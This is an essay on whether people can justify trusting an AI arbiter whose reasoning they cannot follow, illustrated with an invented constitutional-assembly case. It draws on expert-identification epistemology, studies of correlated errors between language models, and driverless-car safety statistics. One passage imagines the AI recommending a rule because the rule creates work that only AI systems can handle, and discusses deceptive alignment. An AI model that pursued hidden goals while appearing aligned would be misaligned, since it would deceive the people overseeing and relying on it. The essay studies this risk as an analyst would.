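# Verifying the wisdom of an arbiter whose reasoning exceeds human understanding

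## Deferring to a decider whose reasoning no one can follow

An arbiter is a person, body or AI system whose decisions others are supposed to treat as settling a question. Courts, referees and central banks are all arbiters, and the people affected by their decisions can usually find out the reasons. A judge writes an opinion, for example, and a central bank publishes its minutes. Verifying an arbiter's wisdom becomes a serious problem when people can't get at its reasons. An AI system might judge better than any person but reason in ways no person can follow. What evidence could then justify people in relying on it, and would that evidence also give it a right to decide for them?

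Suppose a country is writing a new constitution. The drafting assembly wants to put one rule beyond amendment, as Germany's Basic Law does with the protection of human dignity, but its members cannot agree on which rule. They ask an AI system, which recommends that every statute lapse after twenty-five years unless the legislature passes it again. When the members ask why, the system gives them what appears to be its full reasoning. Lawyers, economists and logicians study it for months and cannot follow it. Shorter versions are readable, but the system warns that they leave out the considerations that settled the matter, so the assembly has to vote without understanding those considerations.

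The case is invented, but AI systems have come much closer to it during 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier, as *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts. In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification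 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Mathematicians had excellent reason to accept the result before they could say how it worked.

Software shows a similar shift. Claude was already writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

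Constitutional design is a different problem, and no program can check a constitution the way Lean checks a proof. But Park argues that institutions have already begun delegating judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, and that a system that is right often enough can become indispensable before anyone understands it.

### Whether the answer is right, and whether it may bind

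The assembly has to decide whether its members have good grounds to believe that the recommended rule is the right one, and whether the system may bind the country to it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

The first question is about warranted trust. Trust in a source is warranted when the evidence available to the person relying on it justifies that reliance. The twenty-five-year rule could be the best rule any country ever adopted, but if the members had no good reason to think so, their trust would be lucky but unwarranted.

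A listener can normally come to believe what an expert says either by following the reasons or by trusting the expert. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that traditional mathematical proof is special because a reader can always, in principle, check the argument without taking anyone's word for it. The assembly can no longer do this, so any confidence its members reach has to come from evidence about the system, such as what it got right before, how it behaves under test, or whether parts of its work hold up.

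The second question is legitimacy, or whether a decider has the moral standing to make binding decisions for others. Even if a surgeon is right that a patient needs an operation, and the patient has every reason to believe it, the surgeon has no right to operate if the patient refuses. The philosopher David Estlund gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the inference that whoever knows better should be in charge, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems far more capable than the people they would govern.

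Courts have already faced a small version of this problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The court let judges keep using it to inform sentences but not to determine them, and required warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as implicitly accepting Estlund's distinction, since even a program that predicted better than judges would not gain a right to decide who goes to prison. That arrangement depends on judges still being able to form their own views. If the assembly's members cannot assess the system's reasons at all, "advice" that they always follow may be no different in practice from a binding decision.

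A decider can also have every right to make a bad decision, as when an elected assembly enacts a foolish rule. Evidence about the quality of a decision therefore leaves at least partly open whether the decider had the right to make it, and political philosophers disagree about how much it leaves open. The heads of the large AI companies also argued about this in November 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that society should never give up legitimacy for the sake of efficiency, as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

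### Facts, values and motives

To trust the system, the assembly would need to establish that it is wise, since high intelligence is too vague a standard. Wisdom here means reliable judgment about what to do, which requires knowledge of the facts, sound judgment about values, and good motives.

An older debate about human rulers supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote a long critique of "guardianship", the idea that a class of people with superior knowledge should govern. Rost summarizes his argument as a doubt that any group could have both the knowledge and the virtue this would require. A very capable AI system might have the knowledge, but the question of its virtue would remain. That question has two parts, because caring about the right things is different from weighing them correctly.

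In the assembly's case, each of the three can fail on its own. The system may weigh everything as a wise person would and sincerely serve the country, but still get the facts wrong. It may expect legislators to use each renewal to repair old laws, when in practice they pass them all unread on the last day of the session. The rule then only causes a periodic scare that the laws will lapse.

The system could also predict every effect correctly, including that laws will keep up with the times and that each minority will have to win its protections again once a generation. It could aim for what is best for the country and still give that insecurity too little weight. More data about legislatures would not fix this mistake, because the system is not wrong about legislatures.

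The third failure, one of motive, is the hardest to see. The rule produces a permanent backlog of expiring statutes that only AI systems can process, and the system recommends it for that reason. Its forecasts may be perfect and its grasp of human values excellent, but neither drives the recommendation. (An AI system's "motive" here means the goal its behavior actually serves, whatever its developers intended, and need not involve a feeling.) AI researchers call one form of this "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want while they evaluate it and pursues something else once in use. Rost sets the problem aside by assuming a system that at least attempts to carry out its mandate, and says that without this assumption the discussion of governance is moot. The assembly cannot assume this about its system and has to find out whether it is true.

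All three failures lead to the same one-sentence recommendation. When a human adviser goes wrong, the stated reasons often reveal a false figure, a callous trade-off, or a conflict of interest. Without reasons that anyone can follow, the assembly cannot tell the failures apart, and evidence against one does little to exclude the others. The Riemann proof is strong evidence of reasoning power, but it has no bearing on whether Claude weighs the interests of minorities properly. Park similarly notes that a valid formal proof can rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective, or faithfully answer a badly specified question.

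### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost distinguishes two reasons people may fail to follow a decider's reasoning. *Opacity* means that they lack access to the reasoning or the tools to read it. *Incomprehensibility* means that they couldn't follow it even with full access, because the thinking exceeds what human minds can do.

COMPAS is a clear example of opacity. It is a simple statistical model, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Defendants could not examine it because the developer claimed trade secret protection. If the developer had published the formula, a statistician could have explained it in an afternoon. (In the actual case nobody managed this. The court could not compel disclosure, so even opacity of the curable sort can last.)

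A less obvious kind of opacity comes from a lack of tools. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and a developer can look at every one of them and still learn very little. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent in principle to understand such a model but can't in practice because it has so many connections. Interpretability research tries to supply the missing tools by developing methods for finding out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

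Chess provides the best small example of incomprehensible decisions. Programmers have built complete tables of endgames with only a few pieces, working backward from every possible checkmate, so that the table gives the best move in any position. In 1991, Lewis Stiller's computations revealed a six-piece position in which White has a forced win in 262 moves. Anyone can look up each move, and the method that produced the table can be explained in a paragraph. Yet the chess writer Tim Krabbé, having played through wins of this kind, reported that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game the day before. The reason for the first move is the whole tree of replies that could follow it, and as far as anyone knows, no plan or principle summarizes that tree.

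Better tools can help with opacity by putting hidden reasoning into a form that people can read, but a person still has to read it. If a tool that turns an argument into plain language keeps everything the conclusion depends on, the text may be too long or too strange for anyone to take in. If it drops some of that, readers can understand the summary but have to trust that it matches the original, as they do with the assembly's short versions.

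It can be hard to tell whether reasoning is merely opaque or beyond human understanding. On the day of its release, the Riemann proof looked hopeless to follow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it would have filled about 60,000 printed pages and that Alpöge suspected most of the material was unnecessary. He seems to have been right. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, under half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes that rewrite and a guide for human readers that Rubinstein is drafting with the help of several AI systems. By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages, but its central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did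 not prove. A large share of the difficulty readers had on the first day therefore came from opacity, but nobody knows yet whether some core of the proof will stay beyond them.

Rost expects the assembly's kind of case to be incomprehensible rather than merely opaque. If a system governs better than people because it performs mental operations that people cannot, then forcing it to reason in ways they can follow would remove the advantage. This conclusion holds only if the advantage does come from such operations. It might instead come from speed, memory and patience, in which case people could follow each step even though the whole is enormous, much as a diligent reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion. The literature has no agreed term for the area in between. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the phrase "epistemic opacity" to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who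 used it for computer simulations with more relevant steps than a human can follow. By Rost's definitions, some of what Humphreys called opaque would count as incomprehensible. Rost allows that the distinction matters a good deal, since if the inaccessibility turns out to be mere opacity, one of the paper's two deepest objections to AI authority becomes an engineering problem.

The limits of human understanding may also change. Park recalls a small neural network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. They took it apart and found that it had learned a method built from Fourier transforms, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. They could recognize the method because they already knew that mathematics. Someone who didn't know it could not have made sense of the same numbers, even with the same tools. What people can understand therefore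 depends partly on which concepts they have, and they can learn new ones, though perhaps not before the assembly votes.

### Why permanence raises the stakes

People can usually tell when advice has failed and stop following it. A finance ministry that follows a bad forecast, for example, sees the deficit grow, drops the policy and perhaps stops using the forecaster. The assembly proposes to give up this safeguard.

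To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mistaken policy does one unit of harm for every year it stands. An ordinary adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and people take two years to notice and reverse an error, so the expected harm per decision is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units. If the AI system is wrong only 1% of the time but its rule stands for two hundred years, the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2 units. The AI system causes twenty times the expected harm, despite being wrong less often, because nobody can undo its mistakes.

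Permanence has benefits too. A good rule that is entrenched can help people for two hundred years, and it protects them from later majorities who want to repeal it. If a country can repeal bad rules, it can also repeal good ones that become inconvenient. The assembly has to weigh the danger of locking in a mistake against the danger of losing a good rule because it wasn't entrenched.

Earlier constitution-makers who gave someone great power tended to bar that person from making permanent changes. The Roman dictator, whom Rost treats as the closest historical model for a powerful agent that accepts correction, held full authority in an emergency, but for six months at most and without the power to alter the constitutional order. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The assembly's system would have no army, but it would settle the constitutional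 order itself, and its decision would have no expiry date. Rost's sketch of a bounded role for a superintelligent system also requires regular reauthorization and a human power to suspend or dissolve the role.

Temporary grants of power are less safe than they look. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben on how emergency powers became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. One cause, which Rost takes from the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, is that the mechanisms for handing power over are stronger than those for getting it back. A country that consults an AI system on one reversible question after another could come to depend on it without ever having voted to, and find that dependence hard to end.

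The assembly's case differs from that slow drift because its rule is permanent. When decisions are reversible, people learn something about the adviser from every mistake they find and correct, and they can trust it less the next time. The faults of a permanent rule may become just as clear, perhaps after forty years, but by then people can't change it. Before it votes, the assembly therefore needs all the evidence it will use to judge the system.

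## How a novice can tell who is an expert

Since the assembly's members can't follow the system's reasoning, they have to judge the system itself. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides* (170d–e), where he asks whether one person can test another's claim to know something, and whether anyone can tell a true doctor from an impostor. In papers from 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig accepted that laypeople can gain knowledge by believing an expert, but thought that their reliance is necessarily blind.

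*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses Plato's question and Hardwig's answer, and sets out the framework that most later writers have started from. Goldman's "novice/expert problem" is how someone without expertise can justifiably tell who has it. He agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but the novice may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. For example, a juror who didn't see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is.

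Goldman focuses on cases in which two experts contradict each other. To choose between them, a novice needs evidence about the experts themselves. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. That rule may work well in ordinary life, but it can't help the novice decide which expert to believe.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone with many true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them successfully to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough, because when nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a field, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. A good reputation doesn't make someone an expert either, since a fraud can have one.

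Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, objects that definitions in terms of true belief count the wrong people as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can ask a friend, a world-famous mathematician, any question and get an immediate answer. Max can come up with many mathematical truths, but he is not a mathematician. On Grundmann's own definition, experts have more evidence than most people, reason better from it, and are sufficiently competent as a result. He does not require them to understand why they are right. He counts the mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, for example, even though Ramanujan found correct solutions to hard problems without proofs.

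An AI system whose reasons nobody can follow could therefore still be an expert. Max is the more worrying comparison, because a system trained on the writings of human experts may only be repeating what they wrote. The new theorems of 2026 rule this out for mathematics, because nobody had the answers for a system to repeat, but not for constitutional design.

### Arguments, reputations and interests

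Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice will have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't check whether it's true. Statements the novice can check are *exoteric*. Suppose an economist tells the assembly that expiring laws reduce the cost of regulation. The members can't check that, but if she adds that a neighboring country adopted such a law in 1994, they can look it up. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. For example, a novice who can't check a forecast of an eclipse in advance can check it on the day.

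A listener has *direct* justification for an argument's conclusion when he is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support it. A novice usually lacks this when the premises are esoteric. Goldman proposes that the novice can instead have *indirect* justification, by drawing a conclusion about the speaker from how the argument went. Suppose Adams has a reply to every piece of evidence that Baker offers, while Baker never has a reply to Adams. A novice can't tell whether Adams's replies are any good, but can notice the pattern. Goldman calls this pattern *dialectical superiority*, by which he means more than debating skill. The best explanation for it may be that Adams knows more, which would make Adams more likely to be right.

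Goldman treats dialectical superiority, or getting the better of an opponent in debate, as a fallible sign of expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. Grundmann doubts that even dialectical superiority deserves substantial weight, since a quack can have a reply ready for everything. Counting only good replies would make the test more reliable, but then it would take an expert to apply it. The difficulty grows with the speaker's ability. A very capable AI system could probably produce a fluent reply to any objection, whichever side it was defending, so a novice would learn very little from the fact that it had one.

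Credentials let a novice rely on someone else's judgment of who is competent, so their value depends on who awards them. Goldman points out that credentials are a form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods the examiners consider fundamental and who accept what the examiners consider the basic facts. A degree in astrology could meet the same description.

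In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer simulation that gives some reason for caution about following the experts whom other experts rate most highly. It models only scientists, but it is relevant to laypeople because they so often rely on scientists' reputations. The simulated scientists try to estimate how biased a coin is. In each round, they toss the coin once and revise their estimates, some more carelessly than others. They can all see one another's complete records, and they also take into account the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far.

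This community ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored one another's opinions, and a scientist's standing became a much worse guide to who was right. In the early rounds some scientists had good records through luck. Others moved toward their views, and soon opinions were so similar that it was hard to tell the scientists apart by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait for 50 tosses before consulting anyone. Real science involves much more than tossing coins, so the size of the effect is not a reliable estimate for real science. But the result suggests that reputations can go wrong even when every past success is public and correctly scored.

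Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to investigate. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can use that information. Biases that run through a whole field are harder to detect, because every expert the novice consults may share them.

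Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers once the truth is known.

### What a second opinion adds

Agreement does not always give a novice more evidence, though it looks like the easiest kind of evidence to use because the novice only has to count. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is.

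Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, which tells people how far to change their confidence in a claim when they get new evidence. Let H be the claim that the twenty-five-year rule is the best one available, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both assert it. Then the odds in favor of H are the prior odds multiplied by two fractions:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

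P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, if X does and H is false)

A member of the assembly who gives H a probability of 0.5 has prior odds of 1 to 1. If X is four times as likely to assert H when it is true as when it is false, X's assertion raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If Y is just as reliable and reached the conclusion independently, Y's assertion multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. But if Y copies X, Y asserts H whenever X does, whether or not H is true, so the probability stays at 0.8.

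Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y is not a perfect copy of X. If Y repeats 40% of what X says, and is no more likely to do so when X is right, the second fraction is still 1. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. If Y agreed with X 80% of the time when X was right and 50% of the time when X was wrong, the odds would rise from 4 to 6.4, and the probability to about 0.86. Goldman describes two ways Y might gain this partial independence. Y might do a separate experiment, or might check X's reasons for flaws that X had missed and find none.

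A small group of reliable people who think for themselves can outweigh a larger group. Goldman says that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle that a copied opinion adds no evidence is not true in general, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. A copied opinion does seem to add evidence in at least one kind of case. If a good family doctor sends every heart patient to the same cardiologist and accepts whatever the cardiologist says, the doctor's agreement on a particular diagnosis is automatic. But the doctor's choice of cardiologist is evidence that the cardiologist is reliable, so a patient who wasn't sure of that should become more confident in the diagnosis.

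### Agreement among AI systems

The assembly could put its question to several AI systems from different companies. If they all recommended the twenty-five-year rule, the strength of that evidence would depend on the second fraction in Goldman's calculation. Researchers can roughly estimate this fraction by giving many models the same questions, with known answers, and seeing how often they get the same ones wrong.

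*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 language models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third for random choices. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

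More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together), and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

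A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes it possible to work out what this does to the value of agreement. If two judges make errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Take two judges who are each right 92% of the time when choosing between two answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.6% of cases, and they would be right 99.2% of the time when they agreed. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and they are right about 95% of the time when they agree. Consulting the second judge has raised confidence from 92% to 95%, when it could have raised it to over 99%. (Some of the shared errors may really be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will all seem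 to fail wherever the official answer is wrong.)

Agreement still has some value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority answer was right 72% of the time, but when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

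Kohli estimates that the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that the corresponding figure for people is 5.8. The comparison needs some care because "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the annotators had disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors could therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences in the same way.

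Answering the assembly's question partly requires forecasting what a rule will do over many decades. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters, though figures from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

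Choosing systems that differ more from one another helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen models from five families, training simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 when they came from different families and 0.36 when they came from the same family. But both models accepted a false claim in 8.9% of cases for pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

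Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open-weight ones made nearly independent errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. In their tests, the models whose errors were most independent of the best systems' errors were also the least able to check those systems.

Adding more systems also has limits. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17, so no vote among them could have solved those problems. Seventeen is a small number, but it is about two and a half times what one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. Asking one system the same question many times is not much use either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) did this with GPT-4.1, an older model, on graduate-level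 science questions. Even when at least 80% of its attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Researchers have not established why models share so many errors. The models learn from much of the same text, which could have the same effect as a common teacher. Goldman similarly notes that two human experts who never influence each other directly may both have learned from a third.

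### Whether using the criteria already takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them. But he argues that novices can't use them to settle a serious dispute, because applying each criterion raises questions that only experts can answer.

Goldman tells novices to discount agreement among experts whose opinions are not independent, and people who reject climate science accuse climate scientists of groupthink. All scientists rely on one another constantly, and the right amount differs from field to field, so a novice would have to know how much is appropriate to assess the accusation. The other criteria are similarly hard for a novice to apply. Many climate scientists have a financial interest in grants, and it takes some knowledge of research funding to see why this corrupts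 less than oil money. Experts can also disagree about past results. Levy notes that they still haven't settled how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easiest things to measure.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions in fields where they lack competence. Levy thinks novices who try to judge between experts are doing much the same thing, and are at least as unreliable. In his view, the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts its professors, and someone who trusts a television channel trusts the experts it invites. If people start out trusting the wrong sources, applying the criteria carefully won't correct the mistake.

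Grundmann argues that the appeal to agreement is also circular, because agreement is good evidence only when the people who agree are experts, so novices first need some other way to identify experts. He proposes using membership of the scientific community. Science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, and laypeople can know this without knowing any particular science. They may rely on this selection process until they discover that it has broken down, as it did in the Soviet Union under Lysenko. Once they have identified the experts this way, they can follow the consensus among scientists.

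Levy could reply that this is only another case of extending trust, here to science. For human experts, the two positions may differ little in practice. Grundmann's solution is not yet available for an AI arbiter, because no institution has spent generations selecting reliable AI arbiters.

Levy's argument also concerns only disputes that persist. When a track record is public and easy to understand, he says, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. The criteria therefore look useless to anyone who examines only the disputes that remain. A new AI system has not been through this process, so simple checks may still settle some disputes about it.

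AI systems also offer a way around Levy's point about independence, which is hard to check in people because nobody can rerun the careers of two climate scientists to see whether one would have caught the other's mistakes. Researchers can give two AI models thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often both get the same question wrong, as Kim and colleagues did. Someone who knows no Colombian law can understand that fifteen models tend to choose the same wrong answers about it. This test works only for questions with known answers. Nobody has measured whether models share errors to the same degree on questions of constitutional design, and Levy's doubts apply fully there.

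### One arbiter and no human peers

Goldman's novice has to choose between two experts, whereas the assembly has one system that no human expert can equal. The assembly's members need to know whether the system is good enough to rely on, and evidence that it is better than a rival would not establish that.

The members can't follow the system's arguments, so those arguments can't give them direct justification. Indirect justification doesn't work either. The system could defeat any human opponent in debate whether it was right or wrong, so its victory would show only that it is more capable than the opponent, which everyone already knew. A debate against another AI system would be fairer, but people would still have to judge it.

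No human expert can confirm the system's advice on the hardest questions. If one could, the assembly wouldn't need the system. Other AI systems could offer opinions, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Disagreement is more useful, because if another system recommends a different rule as better, members can know that at least one of the two is mistaken without understanding either.

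A novice can also check whether a system contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." Even someone who can't count could see that a model that accepts both has made a mistake. The assembly could run the same test with claims about constitutions. But a system that rejects the true claim in each pair and accepts the false one would also pass.

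Appraisals are difficult because no examiner has more expertise than the system. Its developer has an interest in certifying it, and a government laboratory's certificate is only as good as the laboratory's tests. A simple program such as Lean's proof checker can certify work far beyond its own abilities, but only if that work is a formal proof. In other subjects, examiners can compare the system's answers with answers they already know or later learn, so the certificate summarizes a track record.

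The members can still use some evidence about interests. If the company that built the arbiter also sells AI systems for processing expired statutes, they can find this reason for suspicion without any expertise. Finding no such reason would not reassure them much, because, as Grundmann notes, honest, unbiased people may still know nothing about a subject. An AI system's goals may also differ from its developer's, and the members can't learn those goals from the company's accounts.

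Track records remain the most usable evidence of expertise, because people can check them without being the system's equals. The assembly could ask the system to predict how the next few sessions of the legislature will go, then compare its predictions with what happens. But the assembly has to vote before it can check the most important prediction, which is how the rule will work over the following centuries.

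## What a record of past success shows

To use a track record, a novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and that seems to take the expertise the novice lacks. A member of the assembly who can't tell whether a constitutional rule is a good one couldn't judge the expert's past answers about such rules either. Goldman replies that the novice can wait until statements that only experts could check (esoteric) become ones that novices can check (exoteric).

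His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Suppose that people there see it and learn that an astronomer announced the date in 2000 and was right about many other eclipses. They can then conclude that she had some method they don't have, even if they learn no astronomy and never find out what the method was.

Repairs give quicker results. Someone who has no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it works again after the mechanic's visit. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for such successes, because the expert had so many possible answers. A person who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in a thousand tries. A doctor who picked blindly among ten thousand medicines, only one of which worked, would get it right about once in ten thousand tries.

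This argument doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the expert's reasoning, so it applies to an AI system as well as to an astronomer. In principle, people could have excellent evidence that a system was reliable without understanding any of its reasons.

Goldman admits that novices seldom know the records they would need. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. The assembly is better placed, because it can demand the system's record or create one, by asking questions whose answers will come in before the vote. (It would have to design the test carefully, since mathematicians have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some tests of forecasting.)

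### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose the system has made 1,000 decisions, and all of them turned out well. It may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability p each time, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a clean record over n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean decisions, that is 0.3%. A system that failed more often than this would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record, but we can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the system would need three million clean decisions.

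Under the rule, testing for rare disasters takes a very long record. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how long for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would therefore have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. To measure their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

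### The record of driverless cars

Ten years later, the self-driving car company Waymo has nearly driven the shorter of those distances. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over the same distance in the same areas, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo's cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. Crashes that caused any injury were 82% less frequent, and crashes that injured a pedestrian were 93% less frequent.

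In three of Waymo's five cities, its cars have had no serious crashes at all. Applying the 3/n rule to each city shows how differently one should treat these three perfect records:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest rate a clean record leaves open (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
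| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Self-driving cars have had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the headline figure of "100% fewer serious crashes" is correct for both cities. It is strong evidence that the cars do better than people only in Los Angeles, where the record is long enough. Over the 8.6 million miles covered in Atlanta, human drivers would have about 1.9 serious crashes on average, and by luck alone they would have none about 15% of the time.

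Waymo has an interest in these results, but outside researchers have also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarizes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. The difference varied widely by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

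### What the argument for handing over needs

If the cars would have had 3 serious crashes where people would have had 58, then keeping people at the wheel on those streets means accepting a lot of avoidable injuries. Someone persuaded by this could extend the argument to other decisions and say that AI should take over wherever its record is better than people's, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

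The argument from past success works well for self-driving cars in cities because future trips are much like past ones, people can see when a car has crashed, and they know how often human drivers crash. There is also no evidence that the cars drive better when someone is counting crashes. All four conditions need checking before anyone applies the argument to a constitution.

Making the cases comparable takes a lot of work even for cars. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures, adjusts for how much of its driving is on riskier streets, and raises the human injury figures to allow for crashes that drivers never reported. The IIHS researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that only 22% described something a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. *Rise of the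 machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, still applies its results only to the vehicles studied. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence of how they would drive on a mountain road in snow.

The assembly has nothing like this supply of similar cases. The system may have advised on a thousand statutes, but nearly all of them will have been ordinary laws that a later legislature could repeal. Suppose 990 were routine and ten were constitutional rules. The full record limits the failure rate to about 0.3%, but only for a similar mix of decisions. Taken alone, the ten constitutional cases leave room for a failure rate of 26%. (With so few cases the shortcut 3/n is too rough, and the exact figure is 1 − 0.05^(1/10).)

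Even the thousand decisions may be weaker evidence than they seem. The formula applies only if each decision is an independent chance to fail. If the system held the same mistaken belief about how legislators behave throughout, and that belief happened not to matter in any of the thousand cases, none of them would have revealed it.

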